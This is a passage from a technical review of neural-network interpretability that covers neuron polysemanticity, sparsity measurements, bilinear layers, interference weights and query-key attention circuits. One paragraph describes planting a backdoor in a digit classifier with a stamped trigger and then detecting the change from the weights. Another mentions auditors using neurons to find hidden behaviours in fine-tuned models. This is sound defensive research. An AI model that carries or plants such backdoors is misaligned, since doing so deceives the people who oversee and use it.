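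For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The far lower figure for GPT-2, under 2%, came from a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI.

Much of the improvement depends on how one treats neurons with several triggers. Cammarata explains most of these as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new triggers from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its training history makes the connection between the triggers obvious.

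A chain of small steps can link almost any two things, so if every extra trigger counts as an offshoot, no neuron will ever count as polysemantic. One could test the idea by mixing texts from several unrelated neurons and seeing how often a judge finds an equally convincing theme. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

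The essay drew both praise and scepticism. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

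Even if Cammarata is right about superposition, neurons could still be poor units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways for neurons to become polysemantic. For example, a network might represent its features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. This wouldn't require superposition, but researchers would still have to find those directions.

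AlexNet, another early image network, provides some evidence of this. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so its neurons may be affected by the architectural problems that Cammarata describes.

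Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a conclusion close to Cammarata's on more theoretical grounds. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons of feed-forward layers, because the stream has a much greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, learned directions could be appropriate for the stream even though the neurons need no replacement as units of analysis.

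### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, made more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%.

Many weak activations could together have a large effect. In this experiment, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts of each layer and removed the 3,776 weaker ones all at once. If each of those added 0.01 in the same direction, the total would be about 38, though with random signs it would typically be about 0.6. Since they were all removed together, the small rise in loss is good evidence that most predictions don't need their combined effect.

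A small average rise in loss can still come from large rises on a few tokens. If the loss is 2.0 per token, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. That could be a slight rise on every token, or a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and no change on the others. The second case would be much worse for someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

The 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert, which the experiment didn't touch (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all active neurons together is more efficient, with 12% enough to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

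inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models (those without routed experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But because the models grew much faster than the share shrank, the number of neurons needed per token went up:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
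|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit. The two results are compatible, because preserving almost all of the next-token prediction takes far more neurons than preserving one grammatical preference. Together they suggest that neuron circuits will stay small only for narrow questions. A complete account of how Gemma 3 27B processes a single token would involve hundreds of thousands of active neurons.

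Sparse activity also doesn't make a neuron interpretable, because a neuron with five unrelated, rare triggers would be inactive most of the time too. inneratom-ai adds that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from how the router sorts tokens.

### One role or several

A neuron always writes along the same vector, but it can play different roles. Different inputs can trigger it, and later neurons can use its output differently depending on what else is in the residual stream. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

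This is a better test than asking whether the texts that activate a neuron look similar, because different texts may lead the network to do the same thing. But the number of modes depends on the method used to trace the circuits and on how different two circuits must be to count as separate. Weighting the count by causal effect also makes rare modes look unimportant, such as the second mode, for tornadoes, of one Colorado neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

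Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also argue for looking at what neurons write. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to prompts about two seemingly unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name.

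Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Individual neurons can therefore be interpretable even when no single neuron stores a given fact.

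### Descriptions that predict activity

Finally, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and describe it in writing, then tested whether the description could be used to predict the neuron's behaviour.

Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test is fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. For a neuron that responds only to Colorado, the description "US states" would do almost as well as "Colorado", since few random passages mention any state. A harder test would use passages about Utah or Nevada.

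Simulating the neuron is more demanding. A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and Tigges and colleagues substituted these estimates for the real values. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the simulation would have recovered about 0.006. The figure applies to strong activations and to neurons simulated individually. The errors from simulating thousands of neurons at once might cancel out or compound through the layers.

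Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These texts go beyond the data the descriptions came from, so the descriptions probably do more than summarize a few examples, though they may still miss other inputs that activate the neurons.

All of these results are best where neurons are most active. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, where large negative values lie. Descriptions of the neurons are also most precise in these ranges. The remaining 94% of activations matter much less on average but are harder to explain. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same weakness when they compared neurons with transcoders.

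Whether that is acceptable depends on which inputs matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to both Goodfire pieces that interpretability is supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. On that view, the choice of prompts is part of the result, because a neuron's weak or rare responses on ordinary text could be the ones that matter on an unusual prompt.

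Practical tests give some idea of how much the neurons' remaining ambiguity matters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, where one can compare each neuron directly with the same neuron in the original model.

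## Bilinear layers and reading a computation from its weights

Researchers find out what a neuron or a transcoder feature does by running the network on text and watching how the unit responds, so the answer depends on the text they chose. The weights are the same for every input, so a description read from them would also cover untested inputs. ReLU and SwiGLU make such a reading hard because the set of active neurons changes with the input. Bilinear layers avoid this problem because their only nonlinearity is multiplication.

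Lee Sharkey suggested using bilinear layers for interpretability in 2023, according to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues worked out a method for analysing them in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) and tried it on images and text.

### From products to eigenvectors

Neuron $k$ of a bilinear layer computes $(w_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot x)$ and writes the result along $u_k$. Choose an output direction $r$, such as the one that raises the logit of a particular token. The amount that the layer writes along $r$ is

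$$r\cdot y=\sum_k (r\cdot u_k)(w_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot x)=x^{\top}Bx,\qquad B=\tfrac12\sum_k (r\cdot u_k)\left(w_kv_k^{\top}+v_kw_k^{\top}\right)$$

Each entry $B_{ij}$ is the weight on the product $x_ix_j$. Since $x_ix_j=x_jx_i$, averaging every entry with its mirror image makes $B$ symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1 and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

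$$x^{\top}Bx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each term now depends on a single direction, and no term mixes two of them.

Take a single neuron with $w=(1,1)$, $v=(1,-1)$ and an output weight of 1. It computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2$, and its matrices are

$$wv^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

$B$ is diagonal with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the units, its eigenvectors, are the two axes. The neuron's weight vectors are the two diagonals, which suggest a comparison between a sum and a difference. A layer could produce the same $B$ with two neurons that compute $x_1\cdot x_1$ and $x_2\cdot x_2$ and have output weights 1 and −1. The eigenvectors therefore match the function the layer computes, regardless of which neurons implement it.

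No other symmetric matrix gives the same function. That removes the ambiguity in the earlier ReLU example, where an imitation matched a layer at (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) but failed elsewhere. A quadratic form in two dimensions has three coefficients, and its values at those three points determine all of them. Determining the coefficients this way in 7,168 dimensions would take about 25.7 million measurements, but we can read them directly from the weights.

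The eigenvectors are still not always the parts one wants, because they have to be perpendicular. Suppose a layer adds the squares of $x_1$ and $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, whose directions are 45 degrees apart. The eigenvectors lie at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees and match neither direction. Pearce and colleagues expect this restriction to matter most when many eigenvalues are large. Each output direction also has its own eigenvectors, so the analysis has to start from a list of meaningful outputs.

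### Digits and negations

For a small image classifier, the list is the set of classes. Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and computed the eigenvectors for each digit, which can be viewed as images. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors respond to signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. Few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

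The eigenvectors looked like strokes only when the researchers added noise to the training images. Without noise, they concentrated on odd pixels near the edges. These eigenvectors were harder to interpret but accurate, because the network did rely on those pixels. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this by using the eigenvectors to design an edge pattern that made the network misclassify images. They designed the pattern without running the network.

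They also tried a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to recognise images that resembled either a particular "1" or its photographic negative. Only one eigenvector had a large eigenvalue, and that eigenvector looked like the target. One eigenvector $e$ is enough to detect both kinds of image because $(e\cdot x)^2$ is large whether $e\cdot x$ is strongly positive or strongly negative. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so they had to train a bilinear one.

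In language models, the useful output directions are less obvious, so Pearce and colleagues took them from SAEs. One output feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories is active on words like "not" and promotes words like "good" and "safe". It depends on two inputs being active together, a negation feature $n$ and a feature $s$ that promotes words like "bad". Like the product in a gated neuron, $ns$ equals a quarter of $(n+s)^2-(n-s)^2$, so it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. If only one input is active, the two squares cancel. The real feature had two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation on tokens where it was active.

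Pearce and colleagues picked this circuit because it was clear, but they also checked features more widely in three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most features were above 0.75. These figures again leave out tokens on which the feature is off. They also depend on the SAE. In one comparison, training the SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The choice of what to explain therefore still comes from data, even though the interactions are read from the weights.

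### Several layers at once

A stack of $L$ bilinear layers computes a polynomial of degree up to $2^L$. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way to decompose such a stack as a whole. They tested it on a three-layer network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers, and could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions with no loss of accuracy. About 90% of the weight in the first two layers' interactions involved a constant input, so those layers were close to linear.

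Decomposing each layer separately hid most of this structure. It gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions for each hidden space, while decomposing the whole network gave between 2 and 13. Both procedures start from the exact weights, but decomposing layers separately cannot discount what later layers don't use. A unit can therefore fit its own layer perfectly and still be a poor unit for the network. The bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

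Exact coefficients also let us compare two networks without choosing test inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define a cosine similarity between the polynomials that two networks compute. It equals 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. To test this measure, they planted a backdoor in a bilinear digit classifier by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images "9". The trained network classified 96% of stamped images as 9s, but its accuracy on clean images showed no visible sign of the backdoor.

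They then measured how much lower the similarity was between versions from before and after the attack than within each group. Comparing outputs gave a difference of only 0.09 on clean images and 0.62 on stamped images, but using stamped images requires knowing the trigger. The weight-based comparison of polynomials gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". This method needs an earlier, clean version of the network, and it detects that something changed without identifying the trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the method to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers.

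### Bilinear autoencoders

Quadratic units can also describe activations. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) replace the linear features of an SAE with quadratic forms $z_i=x^{\top}W_ix$, and reconstruct the matrix of pairwise products $xx^{\top}$ instead of $x$. In an earlier version, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each latent was one product of two linear functions. The newer latents can combine several squares, which lets one latent cover a curved arrangement of points. For example, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is constant along a circle, which an SAE would need at least two features to span.

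On the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, these combined latents gave lower reconstruction error than single squares in every layer tested. In one latent, occurrences of "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol. But $xx^{\top}$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the autoencoder loses the overall sign of the activation. Individual latents also varied between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, agreeing by just 15–50%, although the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave ablations to future work, so their results are evidence about the geometry of the activations but don't show whether Qwen, whose own layers aren't bilinear, computes with these latents.

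### What carries over to gated layers

Deployed models rarely use bilinear layers, though using them seems to reduce performance only slightly. In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer's performance fell between that of ReLU and SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were almost identical, at 1.336 for SwiGLU and 1.337 for the bilinear model. These models had about 30 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to match SwiGLU's performance while keeping the weights readable.

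An experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that an existing model can be converted to use bilinear layers, although according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) this requires training from scratch. They wrote SiLU as $z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ and lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 while training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 120 million more tokens. At $\beta=0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so the layer is bilinear. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same extra training and no conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. That gap isn't negligible, since Shazeer's entire gap between ReLU and SwiGLU was 0.041, though on a different task. The converted model may also compute some things differently from the original.

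Without conversion, the quadratic form only approximates a gated neuron. With gate input $g=3$ and up input $u=2$, the neuron outputs 5.7, close to the bilinear value of 6. In this range the eigenvectors are essentially the neuron's effective encoders. Reversing the input gives $g=-3$ and $u=-2$. A bilinear neuron would still output 6, because it gives the same output for an input and its negative, but the gated neuron almost shuts off, with an output of 0.28.

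Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best quadratic approximation to a plain or gated layer when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For one ReLU with a standard normal input, it is about

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\approx0.20+0.50\,x+0.20\,x^2$$

The approximation explains 97% of the variance, but at $x=-5$ it gives 2.7 instead of 0. It is good for typical inputs and can be badly wrong for unusual ones, which weakens a main reason for reading weights.

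Quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. Belrose and Rigg also used a linear approximation to find directions in the images, and removing four of them brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, so the network depends on those directions. Belrose and Rigg haven't tested transformer layers. Degree 2 is the practical limit because the number of coefficients grows too fast at higher degrees, and even for small images they had to finish the quadratic fit by ordinary training.

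The linear steps around a gated layer remain readable in current models. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied the output vectors of SAE features by the matrix that produces the logits to see which tokens each feature promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as variants of "trust", though the share depends on their cutoffs. Ablations supported this reading. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing such a feature changed the predicted token's logit more than removing a comparable feature did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. These results show how a feature affects the output, but not how a gated layer computed the feature.

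### Interference weights

Even exact weights can be misleading, because some of the connections they imply serve no purpose. In the earlier example of five features stored in two dimensions, some pairs of unrelated features have a dot product of −0.81. A unit that reads one feature in such a pair therefore has a large fixed weight from the other. If the two features never occur together, removing that weight would do little to reduce the training loss.

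Bilinear layers have the same problem. In the children's-story model, 2,048 input features share 512 dimensions. Each output feature then has about 2.1 million possible interactions between pairs of inputs, but the matrix $B$ that determines them has only 131,328 independent entries. The network can't set all the interactions separately, so some of them will be by-products of others.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such by-products a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of one prompt at a time. They studied attribution graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid them. Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured them in a trained transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has one layer and no rescaling steps, so every direct path is a fixed product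 of matrices. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder, tracked its error separately, and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave 331 million "virtual weights".

They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$, it is

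$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Suppose $w=2$ and $s=1$. The effectiveness on a token is 0.5 if $p_j$ is 0.5, but 0.002 if other paths have pushed $p_j$ down to 0.001. When $p_j$ is 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 if $j$ is the right next token and lowers it by 0.57 if it isn't. The weight therefore helps on average only if $j$ is right more than 28% of the time.

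The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths suppress "utions", so the weight has very little effect, and that effect is always harmful. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place. In contrast, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promote Chinese punctuation and characters, and they do help.

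Most virtual weights turned out to matter very little. Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% did harm. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about 8% of the total help, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness alone couldn't separate them.

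Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on about 537 million tokens and helpfulness on a billion. Because both scores depend on data, using them to filter the weights gives up part of the advantage of reading the weights directly. A connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears would look ineffective on ordinary text, and the filter would discard it along with the real interference.

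The filtered model is also too large to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Both figures are larger than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. They doubt that a better score would help much. They think a sparser description would need different units, since the same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Their transcoder still has several polysemantic features, and the model's four attention heads are probably polysemantic too.

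## Query-key and output-value circuits in attention

An attention score is a product of two linear functions, one of the token that attends and one of the token it might attend to. Part of the bilinear analysis therefore applies to every transformer, including those with gated feed-forward layers.

### Two matrix products

Regrouping the matrices in the attention formula gives the score between position $i$ and position $j$, and the head's output at $i$:

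$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},\quad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K\qquad\qquad \text{head}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\quad W_{OV}=W_OW_V$$

Elhage and colleagues call the two products the query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, each product is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a rank of at most 128, the length of the head's query and value vectors. A single head can therefore compare and copy only a small part of the residual stream.

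The query-key and output-value products are better units than the four separate matrices. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ changes every query and key but none of the scores. In a standard head, one can also multiply all queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, leaving the scores unchanged. The coordinates of a query vector are therefore as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.

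### What arrived, and why the head looked there

The simplest way to find readable units in attention is to train an SAE on the layer's output. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, did this for models with up to 2 billion parameters and found features for long-range context, for short-range context and for repeating earlier text. To see where a feature's activation comes from, one can split it by head and source token. If $e$ is the feature's encoder vector and $y_i$ is the attention layer's output,

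$$e\cdot y_i=\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\;\big(e\cdot W^h_{OV}\,x_j\big)$$

The formula takes the attention weights as given. It can show that a water feature at "bank" came from "river" through a head with an attention weight of 0.9, but not why the weight was 0.9.

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have the same gap because they hold attention fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that the graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" straight to the answer. The edge shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended there.

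*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the QK side already legible, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV side opaque, because values are dense vectors with no meaningful coordinates. A pattern does show where a head attends on a given text, but two heads can have the same pattern on one text for different reasons and may behave differently on another.

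### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To explain a score, suppose that an SAE has written each residual-stream vector as a sum of features, $x_i=\sum_p z_p(i)\,f_p+r_i$, where $r_i$ contains the SAE's bias and its error. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{p,q}z_p(i)\,z_q(j)\,w_{pq}+(\text{terms with } r),\qquad w_{pq}=\frac{f_p^{\top}W_{QK}f_q}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Each term in the expansion pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had already used such an expansion to study which feature combinations matter most for a head.

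Take a query token with features $a$ and $b$, whose activations are 2 and 1, and a key token with features $c$ and $d$, whose activations are 1.5 and 1:

| Pair | Product of activations | Pair weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| a and d | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| b and c | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b and d | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 2.1 |

If the only other token has a score of 1.0, the softmax gives this token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-1.1})\approx0.75$. Without the a–c term, the score drops to 0.6 and the weight to about 0.40, so the head attends mostly to the other token.

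The same term can matter much less in another text. If the rival scores −2, removing the a–c term lowers the attention weight only from 0.98 to 0.93. Even a large term can have no effect. In a head without position-dependent scores, the term that joins a query feature to the SAE's bias on the key side adds the same amount to every position's score, so the softmax cancels it. Ranking terms by size therefore explains the score but not necessarily the attention weight.

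The terms also depend on the dictionary. Suppose another SAE represents the query token with a single feature $e$, whose vector is $2f_a+f_b$ and whose activation is 1. Its pair weight is 1 with $c$ and 0.6 with $d$, so the contributions are 1.5 and 0.6. They still add up to 2.1, but the inhibitory term of −0.4 has disappeared. The quality of the list of pairs therefore depends on the quality of the features, even though $W_{QK}$ itself is part of the network.

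Many current models, including Llama, add a further complication called rotary position encoding. They rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position before comparing them, so the pair weight becomes

$$w_{pq}(i-j)=\frac{(W_Qf_p)^{\top}R_{i-j}\,(W_Kf_q)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the tokens. A head rotates different pairs of coordinates at different speeds. If two features match in only one such pair, which turns by 0.1 radians per token, a weight of 1 at distance 0 becomes 0.54 at distance 10 and −0.42 at distance 20. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for ordinary attention but expect the basic idea to extend to rotary and other common variants. The discussion of *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* includes a suggestion to treat position separately, since converting it into SAE features probably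 makes it harder to interpret.

### QK attributions and head loadings

Kamath and colleagues applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given head and pair of tokens, they list the terms by size, with a description of each feature. They call these terms QK attributions. A model has so many heads and token pairs that one also needs to know which lists to read. They therefore compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge in an attribution graph. For a source feature $s$ in one layer and a target feature $t$ in the next, the loading of head $h$ is

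$$z_s\,z_t\,\big(f_t^{\top}W^h_{OV}f_s\big)\,A^h_{ts}$$

This works only if each edge crosses one attention layer. A signal between features five layers apart could pass through one of 32 heads or skip attention at each layer, which allows $33^5$, or about 39 million, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features at every layer of the residual stream. They also tried SAEs on attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, but both accumulated more error. However, with residual-stream features, edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

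In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads respond on the key side to names in general and to the names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names. An earlier set of heads had supplied this information. In those heads, a query feature for first names on the token "Sally" matches a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The result fits an early finding by Elhage and colleagues that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

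The intervention covered 3% to 10% of all heads. Holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed cut the number of heads required by more than half, probably because later heads otherwise start attending to "Sally", which compensates for the loss.

The method was most useful when the answer depended on which heads carried the information. The model outputs "yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, "banana" features feed the feature that leads to the answer, and the small differences between them don't explain why one prompt activates "plausible properties" and the other "discordant statements". The prompts differ in which heads carry the information. The combination of yellow and banana raises the attention scores of what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads, while red and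 banana have the reverse effect.

The researchers tested this by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one, only in the query inputs of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 is 23, using a feature for numbers that are five apart. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the stated one.

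The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which can be computed without the SAE, are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue raises the attention score when query and key share a direction, and a negative one lowers it. These signs therefore support the idea that the heads check for matches and mismatches.

Other explanations were less complete. For the French prompt about the opposite of "petit" (small), weakening "opposite" features on the query side made the model output synonyms such as "faible". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar example, in which a few heads of a model with sparser attention map one cluster of concepts to its opposite. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku's heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and adding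 this feature to a wrong option can make the model choose it. But error nodes hide how the feature arises, so the graph doesn't explain how the model identifies the right date.

Because these examples were chosen, they show that QK attributions can give explanations that hold up under intervention, but they don't show how often this happens. The method also has no automatic way to find the negative terms that keep a head from attending elsewhere. An easy improvement would be to explain the difference between two tokens' scores. This difference splits into pairs in the same way, and it leaves out the terms that the softmax cancels.

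### Singular vectors instead of a dictionary

The singular value decomposition needs no learned features. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

$$W_{QK}=\sum_{k=1}^{d_h}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad s_{ij}=\frac1{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_k\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$. The decomposition plays the role that eigenvectors played for a bilinear layer, but it needs two sets of directions because query and key come from different tokens. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 terms instead of millions of possible feature pairs, and each query direction goes with only one key direction.

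*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses these terms to trace communication between heads. The method starts from a head that attends strongly to some token and finds the singular directions that produce its attention score. It then measures how much each earlier head wrote along those directions and repeats the procedure for the heads that contributed most.

The test used 256 prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The trace agreed with earlier findings about which heads communicate and through which tokens. It needed one pass over the data and no altered prompts, whereas circuit searches usually compare each prompt with a changed version. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) develops the related idea of identifying the low-dimensional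 signals that cause a head to attend.

Like the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer, singular vectors have to be perpendicular to each other, so they don't always correspond to concepts. Rotary encoding also produces a different query-key matrix for each distance between tokens.

### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a property first and then look for its directions. They collect queries $q$ with keys $k^+$ that match in that property and keys $k^-$ that don't, and compute

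$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\big]$$

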